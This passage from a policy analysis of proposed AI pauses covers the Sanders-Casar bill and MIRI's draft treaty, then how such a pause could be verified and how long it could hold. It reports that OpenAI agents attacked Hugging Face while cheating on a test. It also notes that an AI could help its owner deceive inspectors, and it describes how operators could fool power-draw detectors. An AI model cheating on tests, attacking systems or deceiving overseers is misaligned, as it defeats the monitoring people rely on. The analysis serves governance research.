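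Three later proposals are more specific. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill in September 2026. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, have drafted an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes a deal between the United States and China that slows development and pauses it from 2035 to 2040. (Scott Alexander uses the same name more loosely, for any worldwide pause.)

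| Proposal | What would stop | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The calendar |
| 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | No limit | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced AI development in the United States | Until a new agency has rules | The agency's rules, though the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
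| MIRI agreement | Large training runs and much AI research, worldwide | Possibly decades | A decision by the United States and China together |
| Plan A | Frontier development, after a managed slowdown | Five years | The plan's timetable |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means being dissolved.

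The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If it did, the bill would have permanently banned a product already on sale.

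Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) finds a similar problem elsewhere in the text. The bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to the sponsors' press release, today's models can do both. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so an engineer might face prison for training a model without knowing whether it would have one of the traits.

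This criticism is a fair reading of the text. The sponsors want to stop work on models like today's, but a ban on possession would go further and could take away services people already use. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some existing models might remain in a weaker form. A tighter definition could fix much of this problem without changing the bill's purpose.

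The pause could also end too late or too early, because ending it depends on an agency that doesn't exist yet. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without staff, while one who liked AI could approve weak rules within months. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes the bill's permanent, unilateral ban. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop whether or not other countries agreed.

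### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a worldwide pause, a draft treaty with fifteen articles. The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that could act only when both agreed. A technical body below the council would set standards and monitor compliance.

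The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

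These limits are deliberately low, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues want a safety margin because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but computation is easier to measure.

Governments would then have to find the chips. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and keep running existing models for customers. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

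The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods can make a model more capable without more computation. Banned or controlled topics would include better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and more efficient chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each country would have to punish violations, and investigators could interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They also admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

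### How far sixteen chips could get

Anyone could still own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without telling an inspector. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² training operations if it ran at half its maximum speed using low-precision arithmetic. The other times in the table follow in proportion. The last row is roughly the size of the largest training run known in 2025.

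| Training operations | Status under the agreement | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Larger runs need approval | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | Limit for further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | Limit for new models | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | About 1,000 years |

The chip limit therefore works as intended for new models, since few people would run a secret cluster for two years to produce a model weaker than those of 2025. It offers much less protection against people who modify existing models. Many capable models are free to download, and an unmonitored cluster could reach the legal limit for further training in ten weeks. A hundred such clusters, costing about $50 million in total, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week if someone worked out how to train one model efficiently across all of them. This is why the draft bans research on scattered training.

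Better methods would weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for six years, 16 chips could match the largest run of 2025 in about 16 months instead of 1,000 years. A ninefold improvement each year would reach the same point in three years. A single discovery can also reduce the necessary computation suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

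A ban on research addresses this objection only if it works, and it is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. A few people testing an unusual idea may need only ordinary computers, which would make them harder to detect than a secret data centre that uses a lot of electricity. But most researchers want a legal job, funding and the chance to publish, so a ban would probably slow progress a great deal even if some people broke it.

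Another of the draft's assumptions is out of date. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. By November 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do substantial AI research, governments will have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. A treaty signed now would therefore need to be more intrusive than the one they drafted.

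### Enforcement and exit

Under the draft, any member could act on credible evidence that somebody, including a country that never joined, was trying to build superintelligence. The member would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the facility. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

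The voting rules could make force more likely. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the approval of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. A military strike needs no vote in advance. The council reviews it afterwards and can condemn it only if both countries agree. A government that suspected its rival and could not get an inspection might therefore decide to attack.

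A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms might restrain a small country, but they would be much harder to impose on the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

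The pause has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious project under global monitoring. Because the council decides by consensus, either country could keep the pause in place even if the other wanted to end it.

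### Countries that refuse to stop

The most common objection to a full pause is that development would move to countries or groups that care less about safety. This is true of a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, they would gain perhaps two years.

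MIRI replies to this objection that a pause does not need every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect development elsewhere. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. MIRI's argument is plausible because a country outside the agreement would struggle to replace all three companies.

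This reply works better against outsiders than against the two main members, which already have large stocks of chips and could hide some of them. China is also building its own chip industry, so the coalition would depend more on Chinese cooperation each year. Taiwan is a further complication because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

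### Whether a pause would ever end

Some opponents fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. Scientists and governments have paused other risky research, and those pauses ended.

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists replaced the moratorium with voluntary guidelines. These still ruled out especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Two later pauses concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous or contagious to study it. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and kept it for a year. The US government stopped funding some experiments on flu and coronaviruses in October 2014, and resumed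 funding in December 2017 with a new review process.

| Pause | Started | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months |
| Experiments on contagious bird flu | January 2012 | January 2013 | 12 months |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months |

In all three cases, influential people wanted to resume, and someone was responsible for writing the rules that would let them. Many influential people would also try to end a pause on AI. But a pause can last longer than people expect and be reinstated after it ends. The bird flu pause lasted six times as long as planned, and in May 2025 President Trump again halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

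The comparison is a weaker guide to how long an AI pause would last. Biologists already knew how to contain microbes, so they could write guidelines within months, whereas nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Some bans are meant to be permanent, such as the treaty against blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a case in which governments banned a weapon in advance. It remains in force, but few people have a reason to oppose it, while superintelligence could be enormously valuable.

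How a pause ends can matter as much as how long it lasts. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centres that would end only when Congress passed a law expressly lifting it, according to the text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Under that rule, a divided Congress could prolong the halt by failing to agree. A pause that expired unless Congress renewed it could instead end before anyone had solved the problem.

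Some also fear that investors would abandon AI and the industry would collapse. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Companies could still earn money from existing models, but investors have paid for the expectation of much better ones, so share prices could fall sharply. That is a serious political obstacle. Lower investment might even improve safety by limiting the number of chips that pile up during a pause, which the AI Futures Project worries would make progress dangerously fast if the agreement broke down.

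### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A pause would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ten-year pause would lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the pause would save 410 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would result in 600 million deaths if superintelligence would have prevented every death from the start, or 60 million if it would have prevented a tenth of them.

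The pause therefore looks worse to people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease and who count only those alive today. It looks far better to anyone who values future generations, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. The calculation also assumes that progress against disease depends on superintelligence. The MIRI agreement would allow medical AI and existing models to continue, which would reduce the medical progress lost to a pause.

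Another objection is that a pause would give governments too much power. Officials would know where the world's AI chips were and what many researchers were working on. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse this, but they argue that the current path is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research.

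Their reply is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. The agreement would also concentrate power in some countries. Non-members could not own or operate large AI chip clusters, while the United States and China could change the limits whenever they both agreed. India or France might see this as two leading powers protecting their position, and would have reason to ask for a seat on the council.

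### Stopping now or building better AI first

Supporters of a worldwide agreement differ on whether to stop at today's level of capability. Plan A would pause later, after letting models improve under supervision so that they could help with safety research. It also calls for time to use safer but less efficient methods, which a company in a race could not use without falling behind.

One of them has estimated the chance of a very good future under three policies. The figures are personal judgements.

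| Policy | Chance of a very good future |
|---|---|
| Plan A, carried out well over ten years | 95% |
| Ten years of strict compute limits, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

Even on these figures, a crude slowdown is much better than none. But the same author thinks a pause that comes too early or is badly run could leave the world worse off by using up political support and the developers' lead without making AI safer.

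Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the necessary safety research. Early systems may not be capable enough, and later, more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Events in 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, and developers are finding it harder to monitor how their models reason. Plan A requires people to supervise much stronger models than these. If they can, Plan A is the better plan, since human researchers alone might need decades. A government that doubts it can supervise them would be safer stopping earlier.

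### Public support and political opposition

Polls suggest that many Americans would support a pause in principle. In a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never developed at all. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition. In a Gallup poll that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

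Neither result shows how many people would accept a pause that hurt their pensions or helped China. Some voters also oppose AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) mentions a recent poll in which Americans had grown more worried about AI's effect on the environment. Those voters might support a halt to building data centres but lose interest if AI used less power.

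President Trump has been inconsistent about the danger but has never supported a pause. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His guardrails remark leaves room for testing or a hotline, but a full pause would be among the most robust forms of regulation, which he said he opposes.

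The Sanders-Casar bill has little chance under these conditions. Fortune reports that the Republican Congress has struggled to agree on much milder rules. This Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. Even in the new Democratic Congress, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. According to Common Dreams, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. That act would have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for using AI agents, which is closer to what both parties currently accept.

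Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and thinks that some Republicans might vote for it. Companies could still sell their current models, which should reduce opposition. But the bill would need a clear definition of recursive self-improvement. As Reason points out, the term appears only once in the original bill, without a definition. A ban on research done without any human involvement would be easier to pass than a ban on AI-assisted research, but it would not affect the present acceleration.

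The industry is divided over a pause. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The companies have much more to lose than their employees, and few shareholders would want to give up the next generation of models. Amodei wants the government to slow companies down but rejects a pause. Hassabis has said he would probably support a pause that everyone joined, but this commits him to little while no such pause is on offer.

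MIRI accepts that political will is missing, but argues that it can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Their steps towards a hotline in September fit the second stage. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason for caution about MIRI's hope that a crisis could create political will, since it led several chief executives to favour slowing down but led neither government to consider stopping.

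### Where full pauses fall on the two scales

A worldwide pause with limits on chips, training and research rates high on effectiveness. It is the only option that would stop both careful and careless developers, and it would give researchers years to work on control. It rates high only if it covers research and the use of existing models, because a limit on training alone would become much less effective within a few years. A pause by the United States alone rates low because it would gain only about six months to a year. A worldwide pause of six months would also rate low because it would probably end with the main problems unsolved.

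Feasibility is low. The American president and Treasury secretary oppose a pause, China has not offered one, and the leading companies would lose most of what their investors are paying for. Administering a pause would be hard, but less so than getting political agreement, because inspectors could find the largest data centres fairly easily. Small clusters and forbidden research would be much harder to police, and the need to control how people use existing models makes enforcement harder than it was when MIRI wrote its draft.

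## Verifying an international pause and how long it can hold

If the United States and China agreed to stop developing more capable AI, either immediately or once a model crossed an agreed threshold, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Each government would need to know where the other's AI chips were, what they were being used for, and whether anyone was continuing the research elsewhere. Some methods of checking this are ready to use, while others exist only in laboratories.

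| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply-chain records | Who bought the chips | Smuggled chips, and where owners keep the rest | Yes, but with gaps |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | Yes |
| Chip counts and data-centre inspections | Missing, extra or altered chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites | Yes, if the host country agrees |
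| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Older chips, and chips with forged signals | Not in a form that would stop a state from cheating |
| Workload checks with power sensors and network taps | Training disguised as permitted work | Chips without sensors | In small experiments |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | False claims about what a chip did | Work that nobody declared | In pilot projects |
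| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff stay silent | Yes |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts these methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can photograph a rival's territory from space without permission, but it needs the rival's consent to inspect a data centre. If a country expelled inspectors, the other side would lose most of the methods that work on small sites.

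### Finding the chips

MIRI says that inspectors could begin visiting data centres almost immediately to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. But a count is only useful if inspectors know how many chips there should be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

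Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

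The next table shows how quickly hidden clusters could reach 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for new models, and how quickly they could match the largest training run of 2025. The calculations use the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to match the largest run of 2025 | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | No |
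| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | Usually, unless someone disguises it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Very likely, though disguise is possible |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban on the largest training runs, but not the much lower limits in the MIRI draft. To enforce those, governments would have to track the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work well for new chips, because few companies can make them and governments could halt production if tracking failed. As the limits get lower, they expect the search for already hidden chips to fail first.

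New chips could also report where they are. A chip can exchange signals with several servers, and the delays show roughly how far it is from each one. MIRI warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the chip's secret key and use it to fake the location.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so counting chips doesn't show whether a data centre is obeying a ban on training. One way to tell is to measure the electricity each chip draws. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy.

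Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded permitted work and taught a detector to flag anything different, so inspectors don't have to guess how someone might disguise training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 sessions that Kimpson hid among ordinary work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

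The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the detector raised false alarms that often for every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour.

An operator could also sabotage the recordings of permitted work used to set the detector's alarm level. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recorded permitted work, and the detector then missed all the training in one of the disguised runs. It still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it on a known example would have thought it was working. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole data centre, but only with simulated data.

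Measuring how much computation a chip has done is harder than recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that some operations use far less energy than others, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. On Nvidia A100 chips, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. That figure falls to about 6% if inspectors can re-run the declared work and the rules limit how the operator runs it.

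Re-running works only if inspectors have a trustworthy record of what went in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would take a digital fingerprint of all this traffic, which the operator would later have to match to its declared work. The device is still only an outline design. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a related pilot it is building on one rack of H200s. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the equipment's success. It also mentions a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

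Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could work on its own. They expect that cheats could get around the chip and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, though verifying some would need major investment. Experiments in 2026 support both views, since the sensors work surprisingly well on one chip, but nobody has shown that they work across a data centre with a hostile operator.

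### Putting inspectors inside companies

Governments could use human inspectors instead of waiting for this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on their own.

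Inspection would also show each country the other's best research. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and both governments can bribe staff or hack the companies. If that is true, inspection would give away less than it seems to. But the argument is weak for a country that plans to improve its security, and the information revealed would be most useful to a country preparing to break the agreement.

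Inspectors in known companies would also miss a secret government laboratory. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state may refuse to open its military data centres and classified research even if it is complying, and its rival would then have no way to be sure of its compliance. Interviews and whistleblowers are the main ways to find a secret project, and they would also help enforce the MIRI draft's ban on research.

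The chance that somebody exposes a secret project depends heavily on its size. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. A project with 500 people would then have more than a 99% chance of being exposed within the year, but one with ten people would have only about a 10% chance. Fear of punishment could lower these chances, particularly in an authoritarian state. Automated research would also lower them, because a secret project would need fewer people.

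### How much time a country has to respond

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation if it catches the serious ones in time. Gan calculates how much time that is in Section 4 of *Agreements Have a Clock*. The section imagines that a leader and a follower agree to pause for 36 months while both continue safety research. In Gan's takeoff model, a pause of 24 months by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. (It falls only from 99% to 79% if the second country's AI stays dangerous after the first country finishes.)

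The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before it is too late. If the follower cheats, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme.

For an agreement to hold, monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan gives each country these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

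| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and gets away with it (B) | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

An international pause is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5, while one that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because it ends up in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, since its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

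If monitoring would expose a cheat m times a month on average, and the window is w months, the chance of catching one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring. Each country pays η × m for it, and will pay no more than it gains from pausing together instead of racing, which is C − R. An agreement is possible if:

ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η, where ξ = ln[(B − R) / (C − R)]

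The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that the countries will accept. Gan sets η at 27. With these payoffs, ξ is 0.383 and the right side is 1.5 / 27, so the window must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The capability gap stays the same while both countries comply, but they keep buying chips to serve customers and do safety research. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so after 24 months the follower has 16 times as much and could do its own research four times as fast. If it started cheating then, it would catch up in about half the time it would have needed at the start. More compute doesn't help it copy the leader any faster, so the time doesn't fall by the full three-quarters.

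The main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time. The gain from cooperating is 1.5 throughout.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the agreement.

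Different assumptions change this date considerably.

| Change to the example | Shortest catch-up time that works (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
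| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which leaves countries less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because the leader would restart on schedule before a country that cheated could catch up.

All these dates come well before the five-year pause in Plan A would end. The window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that also limited the number of chips could slow or stop the shrinking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on chip production as one part of a system for pausing AI. Such limits would leave less compute for customers, which would make it harder to win political support for the pause.

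### How far to trust these dates

The payoffs in Gan's calculation come from how much countries value survival and control, and Gan says no evidence guides those numbers. The figure for the cost of monitoring, which helps determine whether an agreement is possible, is also illustrative. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which terms would make a pause last longer than for predicting when one would collapse.

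The model's standard for deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of success, and it complies only because cheating is no better on average than complying. A cautious government might insist on a 95% chance of catching its rival in time. Monitoring would then cost about 6.7 by Gan's formula, more than four times what each country gains from cooperating. The model also assumes no false alarms, which Kimpson's experiment suggests is optimistic.

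Gan treats being overtaken as a defeat in itself. But in the same model, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff period first. If only finishing first matters, the follower's cheating would not be decisive, and this time limit would matter much less.

A greater fear of catastrophe can also weaken the agreement. In the game, the risk is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. If the leader believed a race carried the 80% risk given by the takeoff model, it would at first rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the other country. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

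In a trust dilemma, by contrast, B is smaller than C, so the formula requires no deterrence and a pause could last much longer than Gan's dates suggest.

### When the rivals are equal

A country with a lead has time to respond to cheating because its rival has to catch up first. If both countries have the same capability, a cheater is ahead from the first day, and the other country has no time to respond before it falls behind. In that case, monitoring cannot protect the agreement if any lead is decisive.

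If a cheating country needs a larger lead to gain a decisive advantage, the other country has some time to respond. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if the required lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but never starts if it is six months.

Equal compute also makes a pause harder to enforce, even if one country is still six months behind in capability. The follower then catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement is impossible at Gan's original cost but could begin at half that cost.

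How long the agreement lasts also depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. If copying accounted for 41% of that progress instead of 81%, and the follower did more of its own research, the agreement would last only until month 2.5.

### How governments could lose the option to pause

Gan measures time from the start of a pause. Barnett, one of the researchers who drafted the MIRI agreement, asks whether governments will still be able to start one if they wait. *The Closing Window* describes several ways they could lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

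Some of the problems are political and could be reversed, such as companies lobbying against restrictions or states refusing inspections. Others would be hard to reverse, such as the spread of chips to many small owners and new ways to train one model across scattered sites. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo better training methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

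Training methods could improve much faster than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, which would weaken limits on chips sooner. Barnett's estimates of the yearly gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold. If it were 60-fold, two years of progress would let 16 H100s match the largest training run of 2025 in about 100 days. Inspectors would have to look for clusters that fit in a small room.

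A pause becomes harder to verify once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to control much smaller clusters as well as large ones. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve this, because no one has a reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

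Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful successor. The models now speeding up research at Anthropic may already meet this condition or be close to it.

Barnett recommends five steps that governments could take now without deciding to pause:

- They could find out where existing chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
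- They could use export controls to keep chipmaking in a few countries.
- They could pay for research on monitoring chips, and test it against attacks by states.
- They could require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks.
- The United States and China could begin to exchange information about data centres and AI progress.

These steps are worth taking for a government that might want to pause later, since most of them would also help it enforce milder rules. However, encouraging people to rent would give the largest cloud companies more power. Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which is a reason to act early.

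### What nuclear arms control can teach

The closest precedent for verifying a pause is the inspection of nuclear weapons. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors checked missiles and warheads at each other's bases, even though their governments deeply mistrusted each other. The inspections ended in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the last of the treaties in 2023. Rivals can therefore agree to inspections, but they can also end them when relations get worse.

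Rivals have also developed verification methods together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms-control agreements progress. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test chip sensors together before their governments agree on any limits.

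Another precedent is the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on how to check for underground tests. An AI agreement could also start with what is easy to verify, such as large data centres. But small clusters become more capable every year as methods improve, so exempting them could eventually defeat the agreement, even if the exemption seems harmless at first.

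The comparison has other weaknesses. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, but nobody can copy the plutonium or enriched uranium that a warhead needs. Missiles have few civilian uses, while businesses need AI chips every day and will keep buying them during a pause. A hidden AI project might also overtake everyone, whereas a few hidden missiles make little difference between countries that each have thousands of warheads.

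Nuclear inspectors could also count warheads without learning how to build better ones, whereas inspectors in an AI company would see the research itself. Unlike a missile, a capable AI system could help its owner deceive the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this problem may be very difficult to solve.

### What verification does to the feasibility of a pause

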